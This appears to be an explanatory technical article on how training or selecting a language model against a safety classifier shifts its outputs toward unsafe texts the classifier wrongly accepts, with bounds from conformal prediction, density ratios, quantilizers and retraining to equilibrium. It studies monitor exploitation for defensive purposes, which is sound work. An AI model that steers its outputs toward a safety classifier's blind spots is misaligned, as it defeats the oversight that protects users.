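# Performative distribution shift when a system is optimized against a safety classifier

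## How optimizing a system changes the error rate of the classifier that judges it

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that judges whether another system's outputs are safe, either by accepting or rejecting them or by scoring them, in place of slower and more expensive human judgement. Developers of language models use these classifiers as filters, which block rejected outputs before they reach the user. They also use them in training, where the classifier's score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a procedure that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) demonstrates both uses with Qwen3Guard, a family of openly released classifiers that sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe.

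Before relying on a classifier, a developer measures its error rate by having people label a set of outputs and counting how often the classifier disagrees with the labels. The error rate depends on the set of outputs as well as the classifier. In the Qwen Team's comparison, WildGuard, another open classifier, has an F1 score of 94.7 on one benchmark of model responses and 64.2 on another. F1 penalizes both missed unsafe texts and false alarms, and its maximum here is 100. Some of that gap probably arises because the benchmarks define harm differently, but a classifier is unlikely to have the same error rate on every kind of text.

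Performative distribution shift is a change in the data caused by a deployed model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, performs an act instead of describing the world. A safety classifier can cause such a shift whenever a developer trains or selects a system to satisfy it. The system then tends to produce more outputs that the classifier accepts, which may include unsafe ones accepted by mistake, and the classifier's error rate from the original test may no longer hold.

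### Misses, and three ways to count them

The system being optimized is a policy, which assigns each input a probability distribution over possible outputs. A language model is a policy because it can give many different responses to the same prompt, each with its own probability. The reference policy is the policy before optimization. The developer measured the classifier's error on labelled outputs from the reference policy, and the distribution of these outputs is called the calibration distribution, P0.

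A miss is an unsafe output that the classifier accepts. Suppose that of 10,000 outputs from the reference policy, 9,400 are safe and accepted, 590 are unsafe and rejected, and 10 are misses. The example leaves out false alarms (safe outputs that the classifier rejects), a simplification that has some empirical support. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial safety classifier called Jev on human-labelled responses. Jev confidently accepted 30 of 267 harmful responses and confidently rejected no harmless ones.

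The same ten misses give three different percentages, depending on the denominator.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (m): misses as a share of all outputs | 10 / 10,000 | 0.10% |
| Share of unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts | 10 / 600 | 1.7% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are unsafe | 10 / 9,410 | 0.11% |

A filter discards 590 outputs and leaves users with 9,410, of which about one in 941 (0.11%) is unsafe. That is only slightly worse than the miss rate, because filtering removes outputs without changing the proportions among those that remain. Training can change those proportions.

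The miss rate and the share of unsafe outputs that get through are easy to confuse, but they can move in opposite directions. For example, a policy might produce 100 unsafe outputs in 10,000, of which 10 are misses. If training reduces this to 20 unsafe outputs in 10,000, of which 5 are misses, the miss rate halves, but the share of unsafe outputs that get through rises from 10% to 25%. Lee and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against Jev and tracked confident misses, the harmful responses that Jev accepted with high confidence. In their main run on a Llama model, confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. Yet across the eleven runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the share of harmful responses that were confident misses grew in 37 of 44 comparisons, which on its own would suggest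 that training had made things worse. The levels should be treated with caution because other classifiers supplied the harm labels, and a human audit of 200 outputs indicated that such labels overstate confident misses seven- to ninefold.

### What calibration guarantees on a fixed distribution

A developer can use labelled outputs to count the classifier's errors and to set its threshold so that the error rate on future outputs has a provable upper bound. The standard tool is split conformal prediction, which fits the model on one part of the data and calibrates it on a separate part. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) present the method in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

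To apply the method to a safety classifier, the developer takes 999 unsafe outputs of the reference policy that the classifier was not trained on and has the classifier give each a suspicion score. The developer sets the threshold at the tenth lowest score and accepts only outputs that score below it. The next unsafe output is accepted only if its score is among the ten lowest of all 1,000. If that output was produced in the same way as the other 999, it is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, with n such outputs and a tolerated error of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

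The argument assumes that the data points, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though each draw affects the next. The argument requires no assumption about the quality of the classifier. With a poor classifier, the 1% ceiling still holds, but the threshold needed to meet it will also reject many safe outputs.

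This guarantee holds for any sample size, but it is an average over the random draw of the calibration set and the new output. Even if the overall rate is at most 1%, the rate on medical questions, for example, could be far higher if they are rare in the data.

The ceiling in this case applies to the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts. To bound misses as a share of all outputs, the developer can use conformal risk control, an extension to other bounded losses that Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues summarize in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, such as a loss of one for a miss and zero for anything else. The developer labels a sample of n outputs, both safe and unsafe, and picks the most permissive threshold at which the number of misses plus one is at most α(n + 1), where α is the tolerated rate. The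 added one accounts for the possibility that the next output is a miss. With 9,999 labelled outputs and a tolerance of 0.1%, at most nine misses are allowed in the sample.

### Shift from outside and shift that the classifier causes

These guarantees no longer hold once new outputs come from a different distribution, and the distribution can change without any influence from the classifier. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, name evolving deployment traffic as one of two common reasons safety classifiers fail. Researchers usually call such cases concept drift, a term that covers changes in the data from any source.

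Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, isolated the changes in data that the deployed model causes. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They introduced the distribution map, D(·), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying each model. An ordinary test measures the error of a classifier f on P0, but the developer needs the error of f on D(f), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) describes the difficulty as having samples only from the initial distribution when the classifier will be evaluated on the distribution it triggers. Conformal calibration has the same problem, since a guarantee for a fixed distribution may not hold under D(f), as Mahrous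 and Di Pietro point out in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026).

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map from deployed model to data distribution stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. This makes the problem more tractable than drift in general, because the shift is determined by the model the developer chooses to deploy.

### The policy as the population that reacts

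Here the safety classifier replaces the bank's model, and the policy that a developer trains against it replaces the applicants who react to that model. The distribution map is the training recipe, which consists of the reference policy, the prompts, the algorithm, the number of steps and the strength of any penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a classifier f, the recipe produces an optimized policy, and D(f) is the distribution of that policy's outputs together with their true labels.

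The closest analogue in the literature on performative prediction is strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision. Kehrenberg and colleagues model each person as choosing the features that maximize a benefit minus a penalty for changing them. For a policy, the benefit is the classifier's score, and the penalty is for moving away from the reference policy.

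The analogy to loan applicants is imperfect. Applicants seldom know the bank's model and may need years to adapt to it, whereas a policy in training receives a score for every output, and each run by Lee and colleagues produced 76,800 outputs. The map from classifier to distribution is also less exact than the theory supposes. Two of their Llama runs used the same recipe with different random seeds but ended with success rates of 4.0% and 15.3% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. D(f) is therefore perhaps best read as an average over such runs.

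A larger difference is that the formula for strategic classification keeps each person's label fixed while their features change, so the relation between features and label changes too. For example, a loan applicant who rearranges their finances to get a better score may be exactly as likely to default as before. A language model's output has no earlier label to keep. Whether it is unsafe depends on the prompt and the text. If the true rule for labelling texts stays fixed, optimization produces covariate shift, which means that it changes which outputs appear but not the label that any given output deserves.

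In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied a problem that closely resembles optimizing a system against a safety classifier. A protein engineer trains a model to predict the fitness of protein sequences, runs an optimizer to find sequences that the model rates highly, and wants to know whether to trust the ratings. The optimizer determines which sequences are tested but doesn't change the fitness of any sequence. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift, because the choice of new inputs depends on the model's training data. The new data are not exchangeable with the training data, because the new inputs follow a different distribution and are not independent of the training data.

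If the classifier is frozen and the true rule assigns each prompt and output a definite label, optimization can't change which pairs the classifier misses. Under this covariate shift, it can change only how often the policy produces them. Labelled outputs from the reference policy therefore remain informative about the new policy, provided that the reference policy could produce the relevant outputs and the developer weights each one by how many times as likely the new policy is to produce it as the reference policy. Prinster and colleagues observe that an agent has access to the exact action distribution of each candidate policy, and that past and future data differ only in this distribution if the environment is stationary.

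That condition can fail. The mix of prompts may change, or the developer may revise the definition of unsafe content halfway through. Deploying a classifier may even change the true labels, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard distribution map allows this. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe schools that predict which students will fail to graduate and then help them, which changes the outcomes but not the students' records. Scoring a piece of text has no such direct effect on its true label, so covariate shift seems a reasonable working assumption for safety classifiers.

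### Frozen and retrained classifiers

In the one-way case, the developer freezes the classifier and only the policy changes. The task is to bound the miss rate at D(f), the only value of the distribution map that matters here. Lee and colleagues' runs are of this kind. A similar problem arises in control engineering, where *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a conformal threshold as valid only for the policy that generated the calibration data and adds a correction before applying it to the next policy.

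In the two-way case, the developer also retrains the classifier on the new outputs, then trains the policy against the new version, and may repeat this cycle many times. The classifier's misses then change along with the policy, since a retrained classifier may reject outputs that the previous version accepted, and vice versa. Whether the cycle settles depends partly on how strongly the policy reacts to a small change in the classifier. Each round also needs new labels. Kehrenberg and colleagues remark that a deployer can easily observe the new inputs but not their true labels, and that a reliable automatic source of labels would make the classifier unnecessary.

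A new version of a classifier does not by itself start such a cycle. The vendor of Jev replaced version 1.13.0 with 1.14.0 while Lee and colleagues were doing their study, and they then rescored their labelled test items. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset, and confident misses on the human-labelled harmful-prompt set went from 30 to 29.

Researchers have taken three approaches to recovering a guarantee. The first is to keep the policy close enough to the reference policy that the calibration data still bound the miss rate. The second is to keep retraining the classifier until it and the policy stop changing in response to each other, and to seek the guarantee at that point. The third is to treat the optimizer as an adversary that will find any misses within its reach, which requires a bound that holds for the worst policy it could produce.

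## The first view: keep the policy close to the outputs the classifier was tested on

Distribution shift is usually hard to correct because nobody knows exactly how the data have changed. Here the developer can compute the change, because the exact probability of any output is available under both the reference policy and the optimized policy. Dividing the optimized policy's probability by the reference policy's gives the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the output has become. If the classifier is frozen and the mix of prompts is stable, these ratios describe the entire shift. Prinster and colleagues call such a shift self-inflicted. The developer can measure it before deployment and limit it without having to predict how the policy will exploit the classifier's mistakes.

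Researchers in reinforcement learning have long kept new policies close to old ones, usually by penalizing distance or setting a maximum. Prinster and colleagues point out that a penalty weight or maximum distance doesn't directly correspond to an acceptable failure rate, so developers tend to set it by trial and error. For the classifier's misses, a few short calculations can relate these settings to a failure rate.

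### How far the miss rate can rise

Let m be the miss rate under the reference policy and m′ the miss rate under the optimized policy. An output's probability under the optimized policy is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by its density ratio, w. Adding up these probabilities for all the misses gives m′. So m′ is the average, over outputs of the reference policy, of a quantity that equals w for a miss and zero otherwise.

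The simplest bound comes from capping the density ratio. If no output has a ratio above B, then m′ is at most B × m. The developer can use this bound without knowing which outputs are misses. With m = 0.1%, a cap of 10 limits misses to 1% of outputs, and a cap of 100 limits them to 10%. A cap of 1,000 gives no guarantee, since 1,000 × 0.1% is 100%.

A developer who can't cap every ratio may still know how much the ratios vary. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of w under the reference policy, where its mean is always 1. The rise in the miss rate, m′ − m, equals the covariance between w and an indicator that is 1 for misses and 0 otherwise. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here are √χ² and √(m(1 − m)). Therefore:

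m′ ≤ m + √(χ² × m(1 − m))

With m = 0.1% and χ² = 1, the ceiling is 3.3%. Because of the square root, reducing m a hundredfold lowers the ceiling only about tenfold.

The measure that developers most often track in training is KL divergence, the average of ln w under the optimized policy, in nats. Suppose we sort all outputs into misses and everything else. The KL between the two policies can't increase when we merge outputs into these classes, because merging only discards information. This gives:

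KL ≥ m′ ln(m′/m) + (1 − m′) ln((1 − m′)/(1 − m))

The right-hand side is at least m′ ln(1/m) − ln 2, because the parts that involve only m′ never add up to less than −ln 2 and the part left over is positive. Rearranging gives:

m′ ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/m)

With m = 0.1%, a KL of 1 nat gives a ceiling of 24.5%. The formula is loose when the KL is small. At 0.1 nats it gives a ceiling of 11.5%, while solving the two-class inequality numerically gives 3.7%.

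At a large enough KL from the reference policy, every output can be a miss. If a policy samples from the reference policy and keeps only the misses, each of its outputs has a density ratio of 1/m, where m is the miss rate. Its KL is therefore ln(1/m), or 6.9 nats when m is 0.1%, and no policy that produces only misses has a lower KL. Cutting the classifier's miss rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles this minimum, to 13.8 nats. These figures assume that misses are equally common on every prompt. If they are concentrated on a few prompts, a policy that produces only misses needs a higher average KL, and it can't exist if some prompts have no misses.

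### The example under optimization

In the earlier example, 10,000 outputs of the reference policy included 9,400 safe and accepted outputs, 590 unsafe and rejected ones, and 10 misses. Suppose training eliminates the rejected outputs and makes each miss 100 times as likely relative to the safe outputs. The misses then count as 1,000 outputs against 9,400, or 9.6% of the total. If training makes them 1,000 times as likely, they count as 10,000 against 9,400, or 51.5%. The classifier accepts every output of both trained policies, so its verdicts alone would not reveal the difference.

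| | Misses × 100 | Misses × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New miss rate | 9.6% | 51.5% |
| Largest density ratio | 96 | 515 |
| Ceiling from the largest ratio | 9.6% | 51.5% |
| χ² | 9.1 | 265 |
| Ceiling from χ² | 9.6% | 51.5% |
| KL | 0.40 nats | 2.9 nats |
| Ceiling from the KL formula | 15.9% | 52.0% |

(The largest ratios are below 100 and 1,000 because the probabilities must still add up to one.)

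The ceilings from the largest ratio and from χ² are almost exact here because the example is close to the worst case, in which the misses gain more probability than anything else. The left-hand column is perhaps more worrying, because the miss rate has risen 96-fold at a KL of only 0.40 nats. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a large increase in a rare kind of output adds little to it. A cap of B on the ratio keeps the KL at or below ln B, and Prinster and colleagues note that it also limits the other common divergences. But a policy with a low KL may still have some very large ratios.

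A KL penalty can still cap how much any output's probability increases. Suppose training maximizes the average score minus η times the KL, where η is the KL coefficient. The best policy multiplies each output's old probability by exp(score/η), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output's probability grows by more than a factor of exp(1/η). With η = 0.5 the cap is 7.4, which limits misses to 0.74% in the example. With η = 0.1 it is about 22,000, which is too large to limit misses there. The argument also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs may not do.

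### Best-of-n selection and quantilizers

A developer can also optimize against a classifier without training, by sampling n outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one with the best score. The result can be a miss only if at least one of the n outputs is a miss, so the probability of a miss is at most 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 0.1%, this bound is 6.2% at n = 64 and passes 50% at n = 693. The actual probability reaches the bound only if the classifier scores every miss above every safe output.

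Best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two outputs tie. For n = 64 that is 3.2 nats, more than the 2.9 nats of the policy whose outputs were 51.5% misses. Applied to best-of-64, the KL formula would give a ceiling of 56%, which is nine times too high. Two policies with similar KL can therefore have very different worst cases, and knowing the largest ratio is much more useful to a developer than knowing only the KL.

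Jessica Taylor proposed an earlier form of the cap, the quantilizer, in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each of those outputs becomes 1/q times as likely and the rest are never chosen, so the miss rate is at most m/q. With q = 1%, the miss rate in the example is at most 10%. Among all policies with a cap of 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows. Getting a higher average score from the same reference policy therefore requires a higher cap.

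### Reweighting the calibration data

These ceilings assume that optimization favours misses as much as it can, which real training may not do. In Lee and colleagues' main Llama run, confident misses became rarer as a share of all outputs. Instead of assuming the worst, a developer with labelled outputs can estimate how common misses became by weighting each output by its density ratio. In the example, ten misses with a ratio of 515 count as 5,150 outputs out of 10,000, which gives the same 51.5%.

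*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of reweighting into a guarantee. Ordinary conformal prediction gives the calibration points and the new point equal weight. Under covariate shift, the guarantee still holds if each point's weight is proportional to its density ratio. To limit misses, the developer adds the weights of the misses in the sample to the weight of the new output, divides by the total weight, and requires the result to be at most the tolerated rate, α.

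The new output's weight can make this rule very strict. Suppose the developer has 9,999 labelled outputs with an average weight of 1 and tolerates a miss rate of 0.1%. A new output with a weight of 100 accounts for about 1% of the total weight, so the rule rejects it even if the sample contains no misses. To accept it, the developer would need at least 99,900 labelled outputs.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less reliable. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* that reweighting effectively shrinks the sample, so the error rate varies more from one calibration set to the next. A common rule of thumb measures the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 10,000 outputs in the example have an effective sample size of about 990 when misses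 are 100 times as likely, and 38 when they are 1,000 times as likely.

Tibshirani and colleagues' method also requires the new distribution to be independent of the calibration data. Under feedback covariate shift, as in the earlier protein design case, the new distribution depends on that data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang et al., 2022), the published version of the work on that problem, extends the guarantee to this case for any regression model. Its weights account for how the training set affects which sequences the model favours.

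A developer can avoid this complication by keeping the calibration outputs separate from the data used to train the classifier and the policy. The developer can then treat the optimized policy as fixed and use ordinary density ratios. The complication returns over several rounds, when the developer trains each policy on outputs from earlier policies and adds the new outputs to the calibration set.

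*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such sequences. It treats the data as an unordered collection and weights each point by the probability that it came last, which is the position of the new output. Calculating these weights exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible order. Ten points have 3.6 million orders, so any practical version has to approximate.

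None of these methods determines which policy the developer should deploy. A developer who estimates the miss rates of many candidate policies and picks the most heavily optimized one that appears safe enough will tend to pick a policy whose miss rate the sample understates by chance. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, and it invalidates the guarantee even if each estimate is unbiased.

### Conformal Policy Control

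Prinster and colleagues' 2026 method, Conformal Policy Control, addresses this problem by making the choice of policy part of the calibration. The developer starts with a safe policy, one whose true failure rate is at most α. People label a sample of its outputs. The developer sets aside some of these labeled outputs for calibration and uses the rest to train an optimized policy by any method. No further training is needed after that.

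1. The developer chooses a cap, B. Any output whose density ratio exceeds B has its probability cut to B times its old value, and all probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. A very low cap gives back the safe policy, and a very high one leaves the optimized policy unchanged.
2. For each cap on a list, the developer reweights the calibration outputs to match the capped policy and estimates its failure rate. The estimate includes one imaginary new output, which counts as a failure and has the largest weight that any output could have.
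3. The developer works through the list from the lowest cap upwards, stops when the estimate first exceeds α, and keeps the last cap that passed.
4. At deployment, the system samples an output from the optimized policy. If its density ratio is below the cap, the system releases it. Otherwise the system releases it with probability B divided by the ratio, or discards it and tries again.

If the developer of the policy with 51.5% misses tolerated a miss rate of 1% and calibrated on the original 10,000 outputs, the search would stop at a cap of about 4.4, where 0.9% of outputs are misses. The system would release every safe output it sampled and fewer than one in a hundred of the misses, so it would need about two attempts per response. The filter only has to detect that an output has become much likelier than it was under the reference policy, not that it is a miss.

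The search runs upwards because a higher cap doesn't always mean more failures. Training might make most of the familiar misses rarer but a few strange ones far more common. A moderate cap would then allow most of the improvement, while a high one would also allow the strange misses, so the miss rate would fall and then rise as the cap increased. Standard conformal risk control can't handle this. Its proof compares the chosen setting with an ideal one, calculated as if the next output's loss were already known. The chosen setting is always at least as strict as the ideal one, but this guarantees that it is at least as safe only if the loss never rises with strictness.

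Prinster and colleagues replace this step with two conditions. The first, smoothness, requires that a small change in the control setting have only a small effect on the policy. The cap satisfies this automatically, since changing it by 1% changes the probability of any output by at most about 1%. The second, stability, requires that the chosen cap not depend much on any single calibration output. Let ε be the average relative change in the cap when one output replaces another. If a failure counts as one, a success as zero, and α is below one half, the expected failure rate is at most α + (1 − α)ε.

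The added term matters most when failures are rare. With α = 1% and ε = 1%, the bound is almost 2%, or nearly twice the declared tolerance. With α = 0.1% and the same ε, the bound would be about eleven times the tolerance. A developer who wants a meaningful guarantee for rare misses needs a cap that barely moves when one labelled output changes, which is difficult if the sample contains few misses.

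### What the experiments tested

Prinster and colleagues tested the search rule on the task of removing false claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. The system kept only claims with a confidence score above a threshold, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. A stricter threshold can raise this share if it removes true claims faster than false ones. The rule kept the share of false claims, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, at or below the target at 20 target levels from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as the methods they compared it with. No policy changed in this experiment, so it tested the search but not the reweighting.

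The second experiment did involve a changing policy. A learner repeatedly chose which records to label to improve a regression model, starting from 48 records and adding ten. Prinster and colleagues made some records infeasible, mostly unusual ones that the learner would otherwise prefer. On all three datasets (robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending), the method held the share of infeasible choices to the 20% target while the model's error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without the control.

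In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols to maximize a synthetic score designed to resemble protein engineering. Certain pairs of adjacent symbols made a sequence infeasible. Without control, the infeasible share quickly rose above 80%. The method kept the share near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

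These results are evidence that reweighting and capping work when a policy drifts towards forbidden outputs, but they are weaker evidence about safety classifiers. The two experiments with a changing policy used tolerances of at least 20%, which is at least 200 times the 0.1% in the example above, and large weights and unstable caps cause the most trouble at low tolerances. None of the experiments involved training a language model against a learned safety classifier.

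### From an average guarantee to a probable one

Conformal Policy Control's guarantee, like those for a fixed distribution, holds on average over calibration sets, so a particular developer may draw a set for which the true error rate exceeds the target. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example from ordinary conformal prediction in which, with 500 calibration points and a target of 10%, the true error rate exceeds the target 48% of the time. With the earlier threshold based on 999 unsafe outputs, the true rate would exceed the 1% ceiling for about 46% of calibration sets.

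On a fixed distribution, the remedy is a larger safety margin. In the earlier case of 9,999 labelled outputs and a tolerance of 0.1%, a developer who wants to be 90% sure that the true rate is within the tolerance could allow five misses instead of nine. Hultberg and colleagues derive margins that remain valid no matter how often the developer adds data and recalibrates, and extend these margins to shifts with known density ratios.

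In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) pursue the stronger guarantee for policies that change over several rounds. They point out that Conformal Policy Control's guarantee holds only on average, and only for the exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate. The practical version treats all earlier outputs as if they came from one blend of the earlier policies, and the paper that introduced it didn't establish how closely this approximates the exact weights.

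To compute the weights, Guo and colleagues build a table of the probability that each policy gives to each output. They use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row and column adds up to one. The last row then approximates the probability that each output came last. They report that the approximation error was small in their tests.

To provide the guarantee, they estimate how much the calibration data might understate risk for the candidate policy whose estimate is furthest off. They simulate this by randomly weighting each output's contribution to the error and recording the largest error across all candidates. They add the resulting margin to every candidate's estimated risk and consider only the candidates that remain within the tolerance. If none remain, the system falls back on the safe policy. Because the margin covers all candidates at once,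 the developer can pick any that passes without reintroducing the optimizer's curse.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock investment and SafetyBench, a set of safety questions that a language model could decline to answer. The method had the lowest risk of those compared on all three tasks and met the tolerance as often as intended. Over 1,000 random splits of the medical claims data, the new method reliably kept the error within the target on individual splits, but the search rule from Conformal Policy Control did not.

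The new guarantee is only asymptotic, so the chance of exceeding the tolerance is certain to be within its limit only as the number of rounds grows without bound. It also assumes that the list of candidates is finite and that every policy gives each action at least some minimum probability. That may be reasonable when choosing among a few diagnoses, but it is much harder to satisfy for free text, where most possible outputs have practically no chance of appearing. In the SafetyBench test, the sequence of models was fixed in advance, so the data had no influence on later policies.

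### Labels, long texts and changing prompts

One objection to this approach is that it needs correct labels and a starting policy that is already safe. Density ratios correct for how often each output appears but not for errors in labelling it. If labellers overlook two misses in every 10,000 outputs, a cap of 100 on the density ratio could let these grow to 2% of all outputs, and the data wouldn't show it. Even if the developer finds no misses in 10,000 correctly labelled outputs, they can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 0.03%, which a cap of 100 could raise to as much as 3%.

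Prinster and colleagues reply that a developer can start from any policy with an acceptable failure rate, and that a developer who knows little can set a loose tolerance. This seems right, since many developers have an earlier model whose record they are willing to accept. But the reply only concerns how safe the starting policy must be. The developer still needs labels to establish that the policy is that safe.

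Another difficulty is that density ratios for long texts can be extreme. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If training makes each token just 1% likelier, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes about 21,000 times as likely. With a cap of 100, a system that sampled such texts from the optimized policy would release about one in 200. It could sample from the reference policy instead, but it would then lose much of what training achieved. Many of the changes made by training may be harmless, such as a preference for shorter sentences, but the cap restricts them in the same way as a shift towards harmful outputs that the classifier misses.

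How serious this is depends on how far training moves the policy, which has to be measured. For short answers or a lightly trained model, the ratios may stay manageable. For long reasoning or extended work with tools, a cap low enough to give a useful bound could undo most of the training. Estimating the ratios from samples wouldn't help much. Prinster and colleagues note that such estimates are difficult in high dimensions and that errors in them invalidate the guarantee.

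The approach also depends on a stationary environment, and a change in the mix of prompts is enough to make it fail. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always produces a miss and the others never do, so the miss rate is 0.1%. If users discover that prompt and its share grows to one in ten, the miss rate rises to 10%, although the policy hasn't changed and every density ratio is exactly 1. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes, then recalibrating or accepting some loss of control. That may be enough for ordinary drift in traffic, but people looking for misses can change the mix faster than a developer can collect new labels.

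## The second view: retrain the classifier until the distribution settles

Holding the policy near the reference policy keeps the old calibration data useful but limits what training can achieve. In the two-way case, the developer instead lets the policy move and keeps retraining the classifier on newly labelled outputs.

Perdomo and colleagues proposed treating this kind of retraining, which developers often see as a cat-and-mouse game, as a process that can settle. If deploying a model changes the data, they argue, the developer should look for a model that is still the best choice on the data that result from deploying it. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so the data stop changing too.

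### Performative risk, stability and optimality

Let θ stand for the parameters of a classifier, and let the loss ℓ(z; θ) measure its error on a data point z, which here is an output together with its true label. The performative risk is then the classifier's average loss on D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A classifier is performatively optimal if no other classifier in its class has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other classifier in its class has a lower loss on the data that it produces itself:

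θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

To check stability, the developer compares all the classifiers on one set of data. To check optimality, the developer has to compare each classifier on the data that it would cause, which means knowing how the policy would react to classifiers that nobody has deployed. Stability is therefore the easier of the two to look for. The obvious method is repeated risk minimization, in which each new version is the best classifier for the data that the last version produced:

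θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a video platform predicts how many hours the average visitor will watch a certain video. It promotes videos with high predictions, so a prediction of θ leads to an average of 0.3 + εθ hours. Under squared loss, the best prediction for any fixed data is the mean. Each round of retraining therefore replaces θ with 0.3 + εθ. Starting from θ = 0, the predictions are:

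| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 34.0 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions settle at 0.6 hours, because a prediction of 0.6 leads to an average of 0.6. Each round of retraining halves the remaining gap. With ε = 1, each round raises the prediction by 0.3 hours, and no stable prediction exists. With ε = 1.5, the equation has a solution at −0.6 hours, but retraining moves the prediction away from it in growing steps.

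### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimization converges if the loss and the distribution map satisfy three conditions.

1. The loss is strongly convex with constant γ. As a function of θ, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. On any fixed data there is then a single best model, and the slope of the loss grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from it.
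2. The loss is smooth with constant β. Its slope changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data point move by one unit.
3. The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with ε less than γ/β. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart in Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other by the cheapest route.

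The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Take two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so by smoothness the average slope of the loss, at any given θ, differs between the two datasets by at most βεd. At the best model for the first dataset, the slope on that dataset is zero, so the slope on the second dataset is at most βεd. By strong convexity, a slope that small means that the best model for the second dataset is no more than βεd/γ away. (The full proof also covers the case where the best model lies at the edge of the permitted range.)

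Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. In the video example β and γ are equal, so the guarantee holds until ε reaches 1, which is also where the predictions stop settling.

The factor also determines how long the process takes. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold. With 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds. For a safety classifier, each round requires training another policy and labelling another sample. The samples may also have to be very large, because the theorem assumes that the developer knows each distribution exactly. In the version for finite samples, the number of labelled points that guarantees convergence grows exponentially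 with the dimension of the data. Halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies this number by two for each dimension, or by about a thousand for ten dimensions.

### How retraining can fail

Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the theorem can fail if any of its conditions is dropped. In the example without strong convexity, the loss is the outcome times θ, where θ can range from −1 to 1 and the outcome is ε times the deployed θ. The best θ is −1 if the outcome is positive and 1 if it is negative. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, no matter how small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable. In a second example, the loss is strongly convex but has a sharp kink, and retraining again alternates between two values for any positive ε. Replacing 0.3 with 1 in the video example gives the case where ε is too large.

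Strong convexity is a restrictive assumption. Farina and Perdomo point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses in machine learning, are not strongly convex for linear models unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters.

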